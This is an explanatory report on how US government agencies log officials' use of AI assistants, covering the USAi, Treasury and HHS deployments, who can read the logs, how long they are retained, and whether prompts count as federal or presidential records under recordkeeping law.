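# Central logging of government AI use: oversight of officials and control over them

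## What is a log of government AI use?

A log of government AI use is an automatic record of how officials use AI systems in their work. A basic entry contains the official's name, the time and the AI model used. A more detailed entry also contains the prompt (whatever the official typed or uploaded) and the model's response. Engineers call this kind of automatically collected usage data telemetry.

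Government computers kept logs long before they ran AI, mainly for security. In the United States, the current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' budgets and management for the President. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) lists what agencies must be able to tell from their logs, including who carried out an operation, which data someone opened, changed or destroyed, and whose access rights changed. The list does not include the text of what anyone wrote. An AI log can include that text, and officials give an AI assistant things they rarely give other office software, such as half-finished drafts, doubts about a decision, and questions they would rather not ask a colleague.

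### From the keyboard to the model and back

When an official asks a chat assistant a question on an office laptop, the request passes through several systems, and each can keep its own log.

Logging starts when an official signs in to the AI assistant. At the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the sign-on system passes the user's name, email address and logon name to the assistant. The service also collects the user's network address, location, browser and clicks, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026), a type of public statement in which a US agency explains what personal data a system holds and how the agency uses it. Every action after sign-in can then be linked to a named user. Officials who use a public chatbot instead of the approved assistant may also leave a trace, because Microsoft's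 audit tools have a category for AI applications that an organisation never deployed, which the tools detect through the browser or the network.

The prompt and any uploaded file go next to the application, the program behind the chat window. The application may add material the official never sees, such as default instructions that an administrator wrote, passages from office documents or the results of a web search. The text that reaches the model can therefore be much longer than the question the official typed, so a log of what the official typed can differ from a log of what the model received.

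The model runs on a host, often a commercial cloud. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, a manual from Amazon's cloud business, describes logging by the host. Each entry holds the time, the account, the model, the caller's identity, the body of the request and of the response, and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in each. The host fills in every field except optional tags that the caller can attach. The logging is off until the customer turns it on, and it covers calls through one of the service's entry points but not others. If a chat application calls the model under a single account, the host's log records the application as the caller, and only the application's log can link the request to a person.

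The response returns through the application to the official's screen. The application can record the response, along with any thumbs-up or thumbs-down the official gives it. The AI log usually doesn't record what the official does next, such as pasting the answer into a memo or ignoring it.

### One entry, field by field

The invented entry below uses plain words where a real log would have codes. In it, an analyst in a US agency asks the assistant whether an instruction from a superior, the office director, is lawful.

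| Field | Invented entry | Where a system can record it |
|---|---|---|
| User | J. Moreno, analyst | Sign-in |
| Office | Office of Accident Statistics | Sign-in |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 16:42 | Every point |
| Model | General chat model, version 3 | Application, host |
| Prompt | The director told me to take the March figures out of our report to Congress. Is that lawful? | Application, host |
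| Response | It may not be. If a statute requires the figures, leaving them out could break it. Ask the Office of General Counsel. | Application, host |
| Files | Draft report (uploaded by the user); director's email of 10 November (opened by the assistant) | Application |
| Tools the AI used | Mail search, document reader | Application |
| Administrator's settings | Web search off; default instructions, version 12: refer legal questions to the Office of General Counsel | Application |

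The settings in the last row are easy to leave out, but they matter here because the response refers the analyst only to the agency's own lawyers. A reader of the log who couldn't see the settings would attribute that to the model. Including them shows that somebody wrote an instruction to that effect, so the reader can ask who wrote it and when.

Practice on this point varies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for AI telemetry, makes recording default instructions optional. Microsoft lists administrators' changes to settings and plugins among the events captured in the audit log for its Copilot assistant, but a separate Microsoft guide lists such changes among the things the log leaves out. An agency would have to test whether the version it runs records them.

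### Oversight and control

An inspector can use the analyst's entry as evidence about the instruction. The entry shows that the analyst knew of the instruction by a certain date, and it refers to an email from the director, which the inspector can now ask for. The entry is far from proof, because the prompt is the analyst's own account of what the director wanted and the assistant's opinion on the law has no authority.

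The director already knows about the order, having given it, but would learn from the entry that Moreno questioned it, showed the draft and the email to the assistant, and may be about to complain. With this evidence about the analyst, the director could move Moreno to other work or give the next such order orally.

Oversight means checking how officials use their powers and reporting to someone who can act on the findings. It requires audit access, which is the power to read the log in order to check conduct, without power over the system or the staff. Control means deciding what officials do. Someone with operational control can run the system, including its settings, its users' access and its default instructions, or can direct and discipline the staff who use it. Control can be legitimate, since elected governments have a mandate to direct the civil service and somebody has to decide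 what goes into a report. But the person checking conduct and the person directing staff want the same log entries, and a log that lets one of them find an entry will let the other find it too unless something else prevents it.

### Content logs, metadata logs and statistics

An agency can limit how much its log records. A content log keeps the text of prompts and responses. A metadata log records who used which model, when and how much, without the text. Aggregate statistics are totals, such as the number of prompts each office sent in a month. An agency can work out metadata from a content log, and statistics from metadata, but not the reverse, so its initial choice limits what anyone can check later.

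Technical defaults favour metadata. Systems that follow OpenTelemetry record the type of operation and the provider by default, and normally the model and token counts too. Recording prompts and responses is opt-in, and the documentation warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. Microsoft stores metadata and text separately. Its audit log holds an identifier for each message, but the text is in the user's mailbox. Investigators can find it there with the search tools that organisations use to gather evidence for legal cases, and staff need a special role to display it in Microsoft's reporting tools. Whether an organisation using this system has a content log therefore depends partly on who may link the two stores.

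Metadata can still reveal a lot. A Copilot audit record includes the name and location of each file the assistant opened, and a flag if the system detected an attempt to trick the assistant into breaking its rules. AWS publishes a short query that ranks callers by the number of tokens they used, which is useful for billing but would work equally well for finding the heaviest users in an office.

In the analyst's case, a metadata log would show that Moreno used the assistant at 16:42 on 12 November and that the assistant opened the draft report and the director's email. An inspector who has never heard of the order would learn very little from that, but the director, who knows what the email said, could probably guess the question. In a case like this one, leaving out the text hinders the inspector more than the director.

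Statistics protect the analyst better, but not completely. The analyst's entry becomes one of, say, 340 prompts counted for the office that month. That total can help with budgets and training but not with judging the order. But software can also sort prompts by subject before counting them. Microsoft's reports include counts of sensitive interactions for each AI application and a ranking of interactions that the software classes as unethical. If a similar report showed one legal question from an office of five in the week the order went out, the director could identify the analyst without seeing a name.

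### Logs of actions

Some assistants are agents, AI systems that can act as well as answer questions. They can search files, edit documents, send messages and hand parts of a job to other agents. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out that long chains of such actions are hard to reconstruct afterwards. They advise developers to log the inputs, every tool the agent called and with what parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The log should give investigators an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions from which they can reconstruct events.

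Suppose the director tells an AI agent, instead of the analyst, to get the report ready for Congress, and the report goes out without the March figures. A log of the conversation might contain only the request and a message that the work was finished. A log of actions would show that the agent opened the draft, deleted a table, saved a new version and mailed it. Unlike the analyst's entry, which was evidence of a question, this log is evidence that the agent changed a government document.

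It also raises the question, which hardly arises with a chat log, of whether the director asked for the deletion or the agent decided on it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, which they call traceable identity. Under it, an investigator must be able to tie each action to a particular agent, the person it was acting for and the permission it had. They note that systems increasingly create short-lived agents for a single task, which makes lasting credentials impractical. If the director's agent hands the editing to a second agent that exists for two minutes, the record must connect both agents to the director.

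### From separate logs to a central log

How much a reader of the log can find depends on how many offices it covers. In the least centralized arrangement, each office buys its own AI service, and the vendors keep each customer's records separately. AWS, for instance, delivers these logs only to storage in the same account and region as the AI calls, so two offices with separate accounts have separate logs unless someone combines them.

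An agency can also buy one assistant for all its staff. The US Department of Health and Human Services arranged for ChatGPT to be available across all its operating divisions, as HHS (2025) set out in a privacy document. With a single deployment like this, one department could hold the AI records of bodies as different as its drug regulator and its public health agency.

A platform can also serve the whole government. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing and services for the federal government, launched one called USAi in August 2025. Agencies on a shared platform can still have separate logs. In FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that each agency receives its own copy of the tool and that GSA has no access to the telemetry of other agencies' users. Common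 formats make separate logs easier to combine later, whatever the reason for adopting them. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, mentioned standardising telemetry as part of the current work.

Where the data is stored matters less than who can search it. OMB allows agencies to store security logs in many places as long as the agency's top security centre can readily use them. Agencies may forward all their logs to one location, grant access to logs stored separately, or combine the two. A central log brings records of AI use from many offices or agencies under one holder, and it can take any of these forms. An inspector could use a central log to discover that twelve analysts in three agencies had asked about the same unusual order in the same week, which no single office's log would show. Political leaders who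 could search the same log could use it to identify those analysts.

### Who handles the entry

Any such log involves four roles. The user is the official who makes the request, in this case Moreno. The administrator runs the system, grants access and writes the default instructions. The custodian is the body that stores the log and is responsible for keeping it safe. The auditor reads the log to check conduct.

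Under GSA's privacy assessment for USAi (GSA, 2026), users can access their own prompts and responses, administrators can manage user accounts and settings, and security staff can read the audit logs. These roles overlap in practice, because GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* also gives each participating agency's administrator access to that agency's logs of prompts and responses for a limited time. An administrator who reports to Moreno's director would be poorly placed to audit the director.

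US law supplies several candidates for the auditor's role. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside agencies, with statutory power to audit, investigate and obtain the agency's records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. The trial policy names both as bodies whose oversight the logs may support. If the director punished Moreno for reporting the order, the analyst could go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. (It has nothing to do with the special counsels who lead criminal investigations for the Justice Department.)

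All of them need the entry to still exist when they ask for it. That depends partly on the National Archives, which approves the schedules for when agencies may destroy their records. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported new guidance that an official's use of AI does not by itself produce something the agency has to keep.

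## What do government AI platforms record, and who can see it?

USAi is GSA's shared AI platform. Both GSA and one of the agencies that use it have published privacy assessments. According to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), the platform has a chatbot with models from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It also has an application programming interface (API) that lets an agency's own software send requests to the models, and a console where administrators manage the service and track how staff use it.

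Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and announced plans to add more by the end of the year. MeriTalk (2026) gave the planned number as 60. Bordoloi (2026), in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, cited MeriTalk but gave 16, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake. The number of agencies also doesn't show how many people a log covers. HHS reported that its separate ChatGPT service holds personal data on between 50,000 and 99,999 employees and contractors. FedScoop reported that GSA told agencies in October 2026 that it was moving from small pilots to broader "operational use", so more of the log entries will probably concern ordinary government work.

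### GSA's logs of its own staff

A privacy impact assessment by GSA (2026) sets out what USAi records when GSA's own employees and contractors use it. Other agencies on the platform set their own terms. The system holds each GSA user's name, work email address, username, organisation and role. It logs the content of use, including prompts, uploaded documents, responses and feedback, as well as metadata such as times, session identifiers and API activity. Staff accept rules of behaviour before getting access and can't opt out of the audit logging.

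GSA states in the same assessment that the system is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool". GSA limits logging to security, technical support, product improvement, and "administrative oversight and compliance". The last purpose is much wider than the others, and the assessment doesn't define it. A manager could take it to include checking whether staff use the assistant only for approved work.

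GSA also lists the reports it can produce on individuals, which can cover sign-ins, how much and how often someone uses the assistant, the feedback they submit, API activity under their account, costs, and troubleshooting logs for a particular user or session. GSA restricts these reports to security, support and administrative purposes. The assurance about surveillance is best read as a statement of intent, since the system could be used to monitor individuals if GSA's intentions changed. GSA names "mission creep" as a risk and relies mainly on internal reviews to prevent it.

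### How long the entries last

GSA keeps raw prompts and responses for 30 days, then deletes or sanitises them. It keeps redacted versions for analytics and product improvement, with no stated end date. GSA describes two ways to remove identities from analytics data, which are deleting usernames and email addresses or replacing them with irreversible codes. Neither method does much to protect an author who can be identified from the subject of the text. If GSA's terms applied to the invented entry above, the director would recognise the question about the March figures as Moreno's even without the name.

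The record of who used the system can be kept longer than the text of what they typed. In May 2026, OMB replaced its 2021 logging rules (M-21-31) with a new memorandum, M-26-14, because the old rules had made agencies keep vast amounts of data with no clear use. Agencies must now keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year, but these logs need not contain prompts. Moreno's question of 12 November 2026 would be deleted from the raw log by about 12 December, while a record that Moreno used the assistant that afternoon could last until November 2027. An inspector who heard about the order in January would find the metadata but not the question, unless somebody had exported the text.

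Agencies are still working towards these requirements. The deadlines run from when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released its technical guidance. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported the release in August 2026. Agencies have until about July 2027 to reach the level that OMB calls "Advanced". That level requires only three months of searchable logs, even though the baseline elsewhere in the same memorandum is six.

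OMB's rules also let CISA and the FBI request an agency's logs after a known or suspected break-in. The rules exempt national security systems and certain systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so military AI platforms may follow different rules.

### Who can open the log

GSA's assessment divides access at GSA among five roles. A "tenant" is an agency with its own separate space on the platform.

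| Role | What the role can see or do | How someone gets access |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own prompts, uploads and responses | Sign-in, with a role that a supervisor assigns |
| Tenant administrator | User accounts and configuration settings | Management approval and a review of privileged access |
| Technical support | Troubleshooting logs, limited prompt and response data | Need to know, after an incident |
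| Security staff | Audit logs and security events | Approval by the security operations centre |
| Platform administrator (GSA IT) | Platform-level operations | Interagency agreement and role-based access |

On paper, the people who change the settings are different from those who read the audit logs, but the details make this division less clear. GSA says the system's usage logs include prompt and response data, but doesn't specify whether the audit logs open to security staff contain that text. The trial policy also gives agency administrators temporary access to prompts. The table has no row for the inspector general or GSA's privacy office, so either would presumably have to ask someone in one of the listed roles for a log entry.

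These limits apply only inside USAi. GSA expects other systems, such as analytics platforms and security tools, to copy the data. Each of those systems needs its own privacy assessment and retention schedule, so the 30-day limit doesn't apply to exported entries.

When GSA hosts another agency's service, however, that agency's data is private to the agency. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* that GSA works with information on which agencies are adopting AI, what they use it for, how many users they have and how it affects their missions. GSA staff can also access the sign-on details of FHFA's users to run the system, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026).

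FHFA also records that GSA would delete FHFA's raw usage logs within 30 days of the end of their trial agreement, and no later than July 2026. GSA could therefore delete logs that, by its own account, it couldn't read. Whether USAi's logs survive until an investigation can depend on GSA as well as the agency whose staff wrote the prompts.

### Searching by name

The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a system of records notice (SORN) when it retrieves records about people by name or another identifier. GSA concluded that its use of USAi needs no such notice because personal information is "not regularly retrieved by personal identifier". That is hard to reconcile with the reports on individuals that GSA lists, because reporting on one person's use requires picking out that person's entries.

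Both statements could still be true, because the test depends on what staff actually do with the records. The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) uses a form that lets officials conclude they need no notice if nobody retrieves the data by an identifier, even if the software would allow it. But the question on GSA's form is whether the information is "searchable" by identifier, and GSA responded with how often staff retrieve it that way. "Not regularly" leaves room for occasional searches, and investigating a suspected breach of the rules would normally involve looking at a particular account.

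FHFA's assessment has a similar gap. It states that neither FHFA nor GSA searches USAi by personal identifier, yet FHFA may use the data to "monitor for appropriate use" and may share user activity with staff in any FHFA office who need to know. Treasury, by contrast, acknowledged that it retrieves records from its own service by identifier, and named the notice that covers account records and the monitoring of account activity. For personal data inside the prompts, Treasury relies on the notices for the systems the data came from.

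The choice affects what users can find out. GSA states that USAi "does not maintain records about individuals". Staff can see their own inputs and chat history, but the assessment describes no way for them to see or correct a usage report about themselves. A notice would make the Privacy Act's protections apply, although those protections have limits.

Loose drafting could explain much of the inconsistency, which does not prove that GSA or FHFA is hiding a monitoring programme. Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington’s AI policy not addressed, audit finds* reports GAO's finding that agencies lack explicit direction on the privacy harms of AI and so may overlook some of them when they write these assessments. Staff still cannot tell from the published documents how often anyone looks them up.

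### Do the AI companies receive prompts?

The published accounts also conflict on whether model vendors can see prompts and responses. In its trial policy, GSA promises that vendors "do not have access to prompts, responses, or uploaded documents", and FHFA repeats the assurance. But in the June 2026 assessment, GSA lists "AI Service Providers" among those who receive prompt and response content. GSA says they receive it for model processing, under contracts that rule out training on government data.

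The most likely explanation is that the two documents refer to different companies. A developer can license its model to a cloud provider, which runs it. The provider's computers have to process every prompt, but the developer doesn't need to receive a copy. The trial policy supports this explanation because it describes USAi's models as running with authorised infrastructure providers. The assessment fits less well, because another part lists "AI Model Providers" as connected to the system for processing. The distinction also wouldn't apply where one company both develops and hosts a model.

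GSA's assessment confirms that vendors process prompts, but not that they store them or let their staff read them. Anyone hoping to check the agency's own log against a vendor's copy may therefore find that no such copy exists.

### What the console shows and what it controls

An agency's administrators can see its telemetry through the console. USAi's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights* advertises "visibility into user telemetry and adoption", real-time cost data, and analytics that track key topics. According to FedTech, an agency can also see which of its components use AI and for what categories of task.

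The same console contains the controls. Administrators can:

- create and manage accounts, permissions and access levels
- decide who may use which models
- control API use from one place
- choose which types of sensitive data the console watches for.

Monitoring can help an agency protect sensitive data, for instance by showing whether staff are pasting Social Security numbers into a chatbot. But USAi's description lists no limits on what an agency may watch for, so an administrator could presumably set the console to look for the March accident figures instead.

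It is less clear whether administrators can change the chatbot's default instructions, such as the one that led it to refer the analyst to the agency's lawyers. GSA's assessment mentions "configuration settings" but doesn't list them. FedTech reports that agencies can apply their own guardrails, which could include such instructions.

GSA officials mostly describe the telemetry as a management tool. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Whitman (2025) says it allows real-time tracking of model use, API calls and "user activity", which helps offices plan their budgets. It also helps GSA detect bias, anomalous behaviour, or a decline in a model's performance. Whitman told Nextgov/FCW that an organisation can use the platform to see what is happening and "make sure that you're on mission alignment".

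"Mission alignment" probably means checking whether an agency's AI use supports its priorities, since Whitman was discussing adoption and whether the tools are worth buying. But the agency's leaders set those priorities, and data on the subjects staff work on could also show leaders where staff are spending time on something else. GSA's statements don't show that any agency has used the console this way.

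Agencies also have a financial reason to measure use. In September 2026, GSA began charging for USAi, with a platform fee plus the cost of each agency's usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). OpenAI's discount deal with the government moved from a flat fee to usage-based pricing the same month (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

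Whitman argued for this approach in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), citing a wide gap between heavy and light users. Whitman also wanted agencies to control API use centrally, because costs can rise quickly. An agency that pays by use has to count use, probably by account if it wants to know where the money goes. Billing doesn't require the text of prompts, so it can justify a metadata log but not a content log.

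Managers also run the bodies that supervise AI at GSA. The agency's AI governance board is chaired by the deputy administrator and reports to the GSA administrator. Its members include the heads of human resources, legal affairs, IT and privacy. Below it, an AI Oversight Committee reviews proposed uses of AI. Whitman's plan does not list the inspector general's office as represented on either body. That may suit the committee's job of approving AI systems rather than investigating officials, but it means "oversight" in GSA's documents often refers to supervision by management, which this report would class as operational control.

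### ChatGPT at Treasury and HHS

Treasury and HHS gave their staff ChatGPT directly instead of using USAi. Their assessments describe similar services with quite different arrangements for the logs.

| | GSA: USAi | FHFA: USAi | Treasury Department: ChatGPT Enterprise | HHS: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Raw text 30 days; redacted text with no stated end | Raw usage logs until July 2026 at the latest | Chats 30 days and uploads 48 hours, with a further copy of chats at the security centre | 30 days |
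| Retrieval by name or identifier | "Not regularly" | No | Yes | No |
| Who can see user data | Depends on role | Any FHFA office with a need to know, for activity data | Security centre, for prompts and conversations | Administrators, for personal data |
| The AI company | Processes prompts, may not train on them | Has no access to prompts | May not train on them | Model trains on inputs |

Deleting a chat from ChatGPT at Treasury doesn't remove every copy, because the department uses OpenAI's Compliance API, a connection for exporting records, to send prompts, conversations and the names of uploaded files to its security operations centre. The 30-day limit applies to ChatGPT itself. For the exported copies, the assessment refers only to the department's general retention policies. An inspector might be able to read a conversation months later but see only the names of any files the official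 uploaded.

Someone skimming Treasury's assessment could easily miss this content log. On the form's checklist of monitoring data, officials left the box for "internet or other queries that users run" empty, although the same document describes how prompts are forwarded. The form was probably written before people expected a query to be a long conversation about someone's work.

Treasury separates some roles, since one office runs the accounts while the security centre receives the text. The arrangement offers less reassurance to staff whose prompts the centre reads. Treasury keeps an audit log to make sure users follow the rules of behaviour. It also states that it doesn't use the records for adverse decisions about individuals, but the form links that phrase to rights, benefits and privileges under federal programmes, so the statement may not rule out disciplining an employee over a prompt.

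How risky a log is for staff also depends on what they are allowed to type. HHS bars staff from entering internal deliberative or pre-decisional content. If Moreno worked at HHS, uploading the draft report would probably break that rule, and the log entry that recorded the director's order would also be evidence of Moreno's misconduct. Treasury lets staff use ChatGPT with all but the most sensitive data, so the same upload might be allowed there.

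HHS also states that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization", but promises not to share information externally. These statements are hard to reconcile because an outside company develops the model. Treasury states that OpenAI doesn't train on Treasury data, and the HHS sentence about training may be a mistake. HHS staff submitted the assessment on 28 August 2025, and all its reviewers had approved it by the next day.

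Not every part of the government has chosen the 30-day limit that GSA, Treasury and HHS use. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), apparently a US Army memo reposted by an unofficial website, tells system owners to capture and store prompts and AI output as potential records. According to FedScoop, the National Archives takes a narrower view and exempts unused query results that served only an official's "personal convenience".

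## Are officials' prompts public records?

Whether an official's prompts are public records depends mainly on where the official works. Washington State's archives treat any prompt about public business as a public record. The US National Archives treats a federal official's prompt as a record only if there is a further reason to keep it, such as the official sharing it with colleagues or the agency relying on it. Otherwise the agency can delete the prompt at any time, so it may no longer exist when an inspector or journalist asks for it.

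### The federal definition

Congress passed the Federal Records Act in 1950 on the recommendation of the Hoover Commission, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). The Act requires agencies to make and keep records that adequately document their organisation, policies, decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how this duty applies to AI. William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August 2026 as memo AC 11.2026.

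Information must meet two conditions to be a federal record. First, an agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of what the government did or because the data in it are valuable. The table applies the memo's explanation of each term to the invented exchange in which the analyst, Moreno, asked whether the director could lawfully remove the March figures from a report to Congress.

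| Term | Meaning in the memo | Moreno's exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Made | An employee or contractor created the information in the course of official duties | Yes, for the prompt |
| Received | Agency staff accepted or collected the information in the course of official duties | Probably, for the response, if an agency system captured it and Moreno used it for work |
| Preserved | The agency files or stores the information systematically | Doubtful, because keeping an entry in an AI system's log is not enough |
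| Appropriate for preservation | The agency should keep the information for legal or business reasons, even if no policy covers it | Arguable, because the exchange concerns a possible breach of the law |

Most work prompts easily meet the first half of the definition, so whether they are records usually depends on the second half. Responses may not meet the first half because, according to the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. An agency that leaves its chat history with a vendor may therefore have a weaker duty to keep it than one that copies the history into its own files.

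The memo also lists factors that suggest information is a record, including whether the agency used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it, built it into its systems or controlled it. The memo doesn't weight these factors or say how many are enough. Prompts saved in an agency system and circulated are likely records, as are AI meeting summaries that serve as the official account. Rough notes that their author doesn't share are likely not records.

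If Moreno read the response, worried about it and told nobody, the exchange would look a lot like a rough note. It would probably become a record if Moreno forwarded it to the agency's lawyers. The director's order is different because agencies must have policies ensuring that they document substantive decisions, including oral ones. In principle, an inspector shouldn't need Moreno's prompt to learn about the order. But an official who gives an improper order has good reason not to write it down, so the prompt may be the only trace of it.

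The case is stronger for preserving the default instructions that sent Moreno to the agency's own lawyers. The memo lists documentation of an AI platform's general operations as a likely record, which would probably include such instructions.

### Unused research and an investigated employee

The National Archives illustrates the definition with two scenarios. In the first, an employee asks an AI platform preliminary questions for a white paper and leaves the history switched on in case she wants to look back. She then changes the focus of her assignment. She does not use the answers, save them in an agency system or show them to a colleague, so they are likely non-records.

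This seems sensible for research that led nowhere. But if she changed the paper's focus because of what the AI told her, the answers shaped the paper even though none of their text went into it. The log would look the same in both cases, and only the employee could say which had happened.

In the second scenario, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, so it captures the trail of that person's AI use for a set period to investigate. The agency's filing rules require it to store reports of internet activity with the investigation's case file. The captured trail has become a federal record, although the memo says that merely retaining such a trail in the AI system doesn't make it one.

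Each agency decides which of its AI materials are records. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the line between personal convenience and a federal record as a grey area that agencies could interpret in many ways. Their decisions affect many people, since GSA's AI deals had over 3.4 million government users in May, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

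### When an agency may destroy a record

Agencies can destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, but they need no permission to destroy non-records. The General Records Schedules cover types of records common to most agencies, and agencies can submit their own schedules for the rest.

One of the general schedules has two categories that allow agencies to delete many AI records quickly. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when it no longer needs it. An intermediary record is one somebody uses to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once that record exists.

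The intermediary rule could let agencies delete important evidence. Suppose the director asks the assistant to rewrite the report without the March figures and sends the result to Congress. The finished report is a record with its own retention period, but the prompt could count as an intermediary record, which the agency could delete as soon as the report was finished. Congress would then have the report but not the instruction that removed the figures. The agency could keep the prompt for longer if it decided that the prompt documents a substantive decision, but somebody would have to recognise this before deleting it.

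Under the memo, the schedule for other records depends on what the AI produced. An email written with AI follows the schedule for emails, and a final report follows the one for reports. General schedules also cover user logs and system access records, but only when an agency has brought the logs into its own systems and used them in its business.

The memo covers only the Federal Records Act. It sets no policy on collecting evidence for lawsuits, so a court case may require an agency to keep prompts that records law would let it delete.

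### Does preservation follow the agency's interest in its staff?

In the second scenario, an agency could preserve evidence about an employee while deleting evidence about its own conduct. Suppose twelve analysts ask the assistant whether the same order is lawful, and all of them then keep quiet. The public might learn something important about the agency from their questions, but the memo's examples suggest that the questions are not records. If the security department suspects one of the analysts of wasting computer time and captures that person's log, that log becomes a record, while the agency remains free to delete the other eleven.

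The memo supports the view that an agency must keep AI material it relies on in decisions, whether or not it investigates anybody. It lists reliance in decision-making among the main factors and mentions investigations only as one example of official business. An agency that used a log to review a policy or answer a public complaint would create a record in the same way. Preserving an investigation file can also protect the employee, who may need the log to contest an accusation.

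The reply is correct about the rule, but the rule will probably work better for investigations than for decisions. An investigator who captures a log knows that it is evidence and has a case file to put it in. An official who relies on a chatbot's answer may not think of it as a record, and the AI log usually doesn't record what the official did with the answer. Somebody has to identify the material before the system deletes it, which on USAi can mean within 30 days. No published figures show how often agencies do this in time.

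Reliance also leaves out some of what an inspector might want to see, including warnings that officials ignored. If an assistant warned the director that removing the figures could break the law, and the director removed them anyway, the director could say the warning played no part in the decision. An inspector might still consider it the most important entry in the log, because it would show what the director knew.

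The agency could still argue that a warning of this kind is "appropriate for preservation". The memo gives that argument some support because it requires agencies' records policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress. But the agency itself decides, and the people who make the decision may report to the person whose conduct is in question.

Keeping every prompt would close these gaps, but the director would then be able to search Moreno's questions for years. The memo itself suggests a better approach, in which an agency might require staff who handle public requests for documents to save the prompts that directed an AI search in each case file. Agencies could do the same for other important decisions, such as refusing a benefit or changing a report to Congress. That would preserve the prompts behind the decision without preserving everything else the staff typed. But it wouldn't preserve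 Moreno's private question, and it would depend on officials to file prompts that might embarrass them.

### The president's chats with Grok

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, covers the president's papers. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal to make official presidential records public property. In October 2026, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, applied it to AI.

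House Judiciary Democrats (2026) argued in a letter to President Trump dated 28 October that prompts and responses are presidential records when the president or White House staff use a chatbot for official duties. The letter followed a TIME report about an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. According to an official who was there, Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Trump reportedly also asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, which they did weeks later. Grok's response was that many would probably celebrate.

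The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation. The letter also cites a US strike on an Iranian school and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, but neither case establishes that Grok played a part. The lawmakers can argue for preserving the chats without such proof, because the chats would help show how much the president relied on the answers. The letter also argues for keeping them because discussing military plans with a private chatbot is a security risk and the chatbot's owner could manipulate its advice.

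Their argument looks strong on the text of the Act, which covers documentary material that the president or close staff create or receive in the course of activities that relate to the president's duties. The passage they quote lacks the federal definition's requirement that the material be appropriate for preservation. A question to Grok about capturing a foreign leader would seem to qualify easily. The Act excludes purely personal records, so some questions about the president's legacy might fall outside it.

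### Is the Presidential Records Act still in force?

The Justice Department says the Act is unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (1 April 2026) argues that Congress has no power to take control of a president's papers. It relies heavily on history, noting that presidents treated their papers as private property for almost two centuries before Watergate. The opinion acknowledges that the older practice lost some records of public interest, but describes this as a loss that people accepted. The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

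The White House then announced a narrower preservation policy. Historians and a watchdog group sued, alleging that the policy exempted communications on unofficial messaging accounts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. Such an exemption could matter for AI if officials use chatbots through personal accounts. The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* reports that the White House said it would still preserve records under its own policy.

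On 20 May, Judge John Bates ruled that the Act is probably constitutional and places only a minimal burden on the presidency. He ordered White House staff to comply with it, including for documents on personal devices, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). The order covers the chief of staff and the National Security Council, among others, but CBS News reported that it does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance.

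The order may not cover every record of the Grok session. If an aide typed the questions or saved the answers, the order requires that aide to preserve them. If Trump typed the questions, the judge's reading of the Act would still protect them, but no court has ordered him to comply. If the session ran on Musk's account, the only full copy might be with his company, which is not a defendant in the case.

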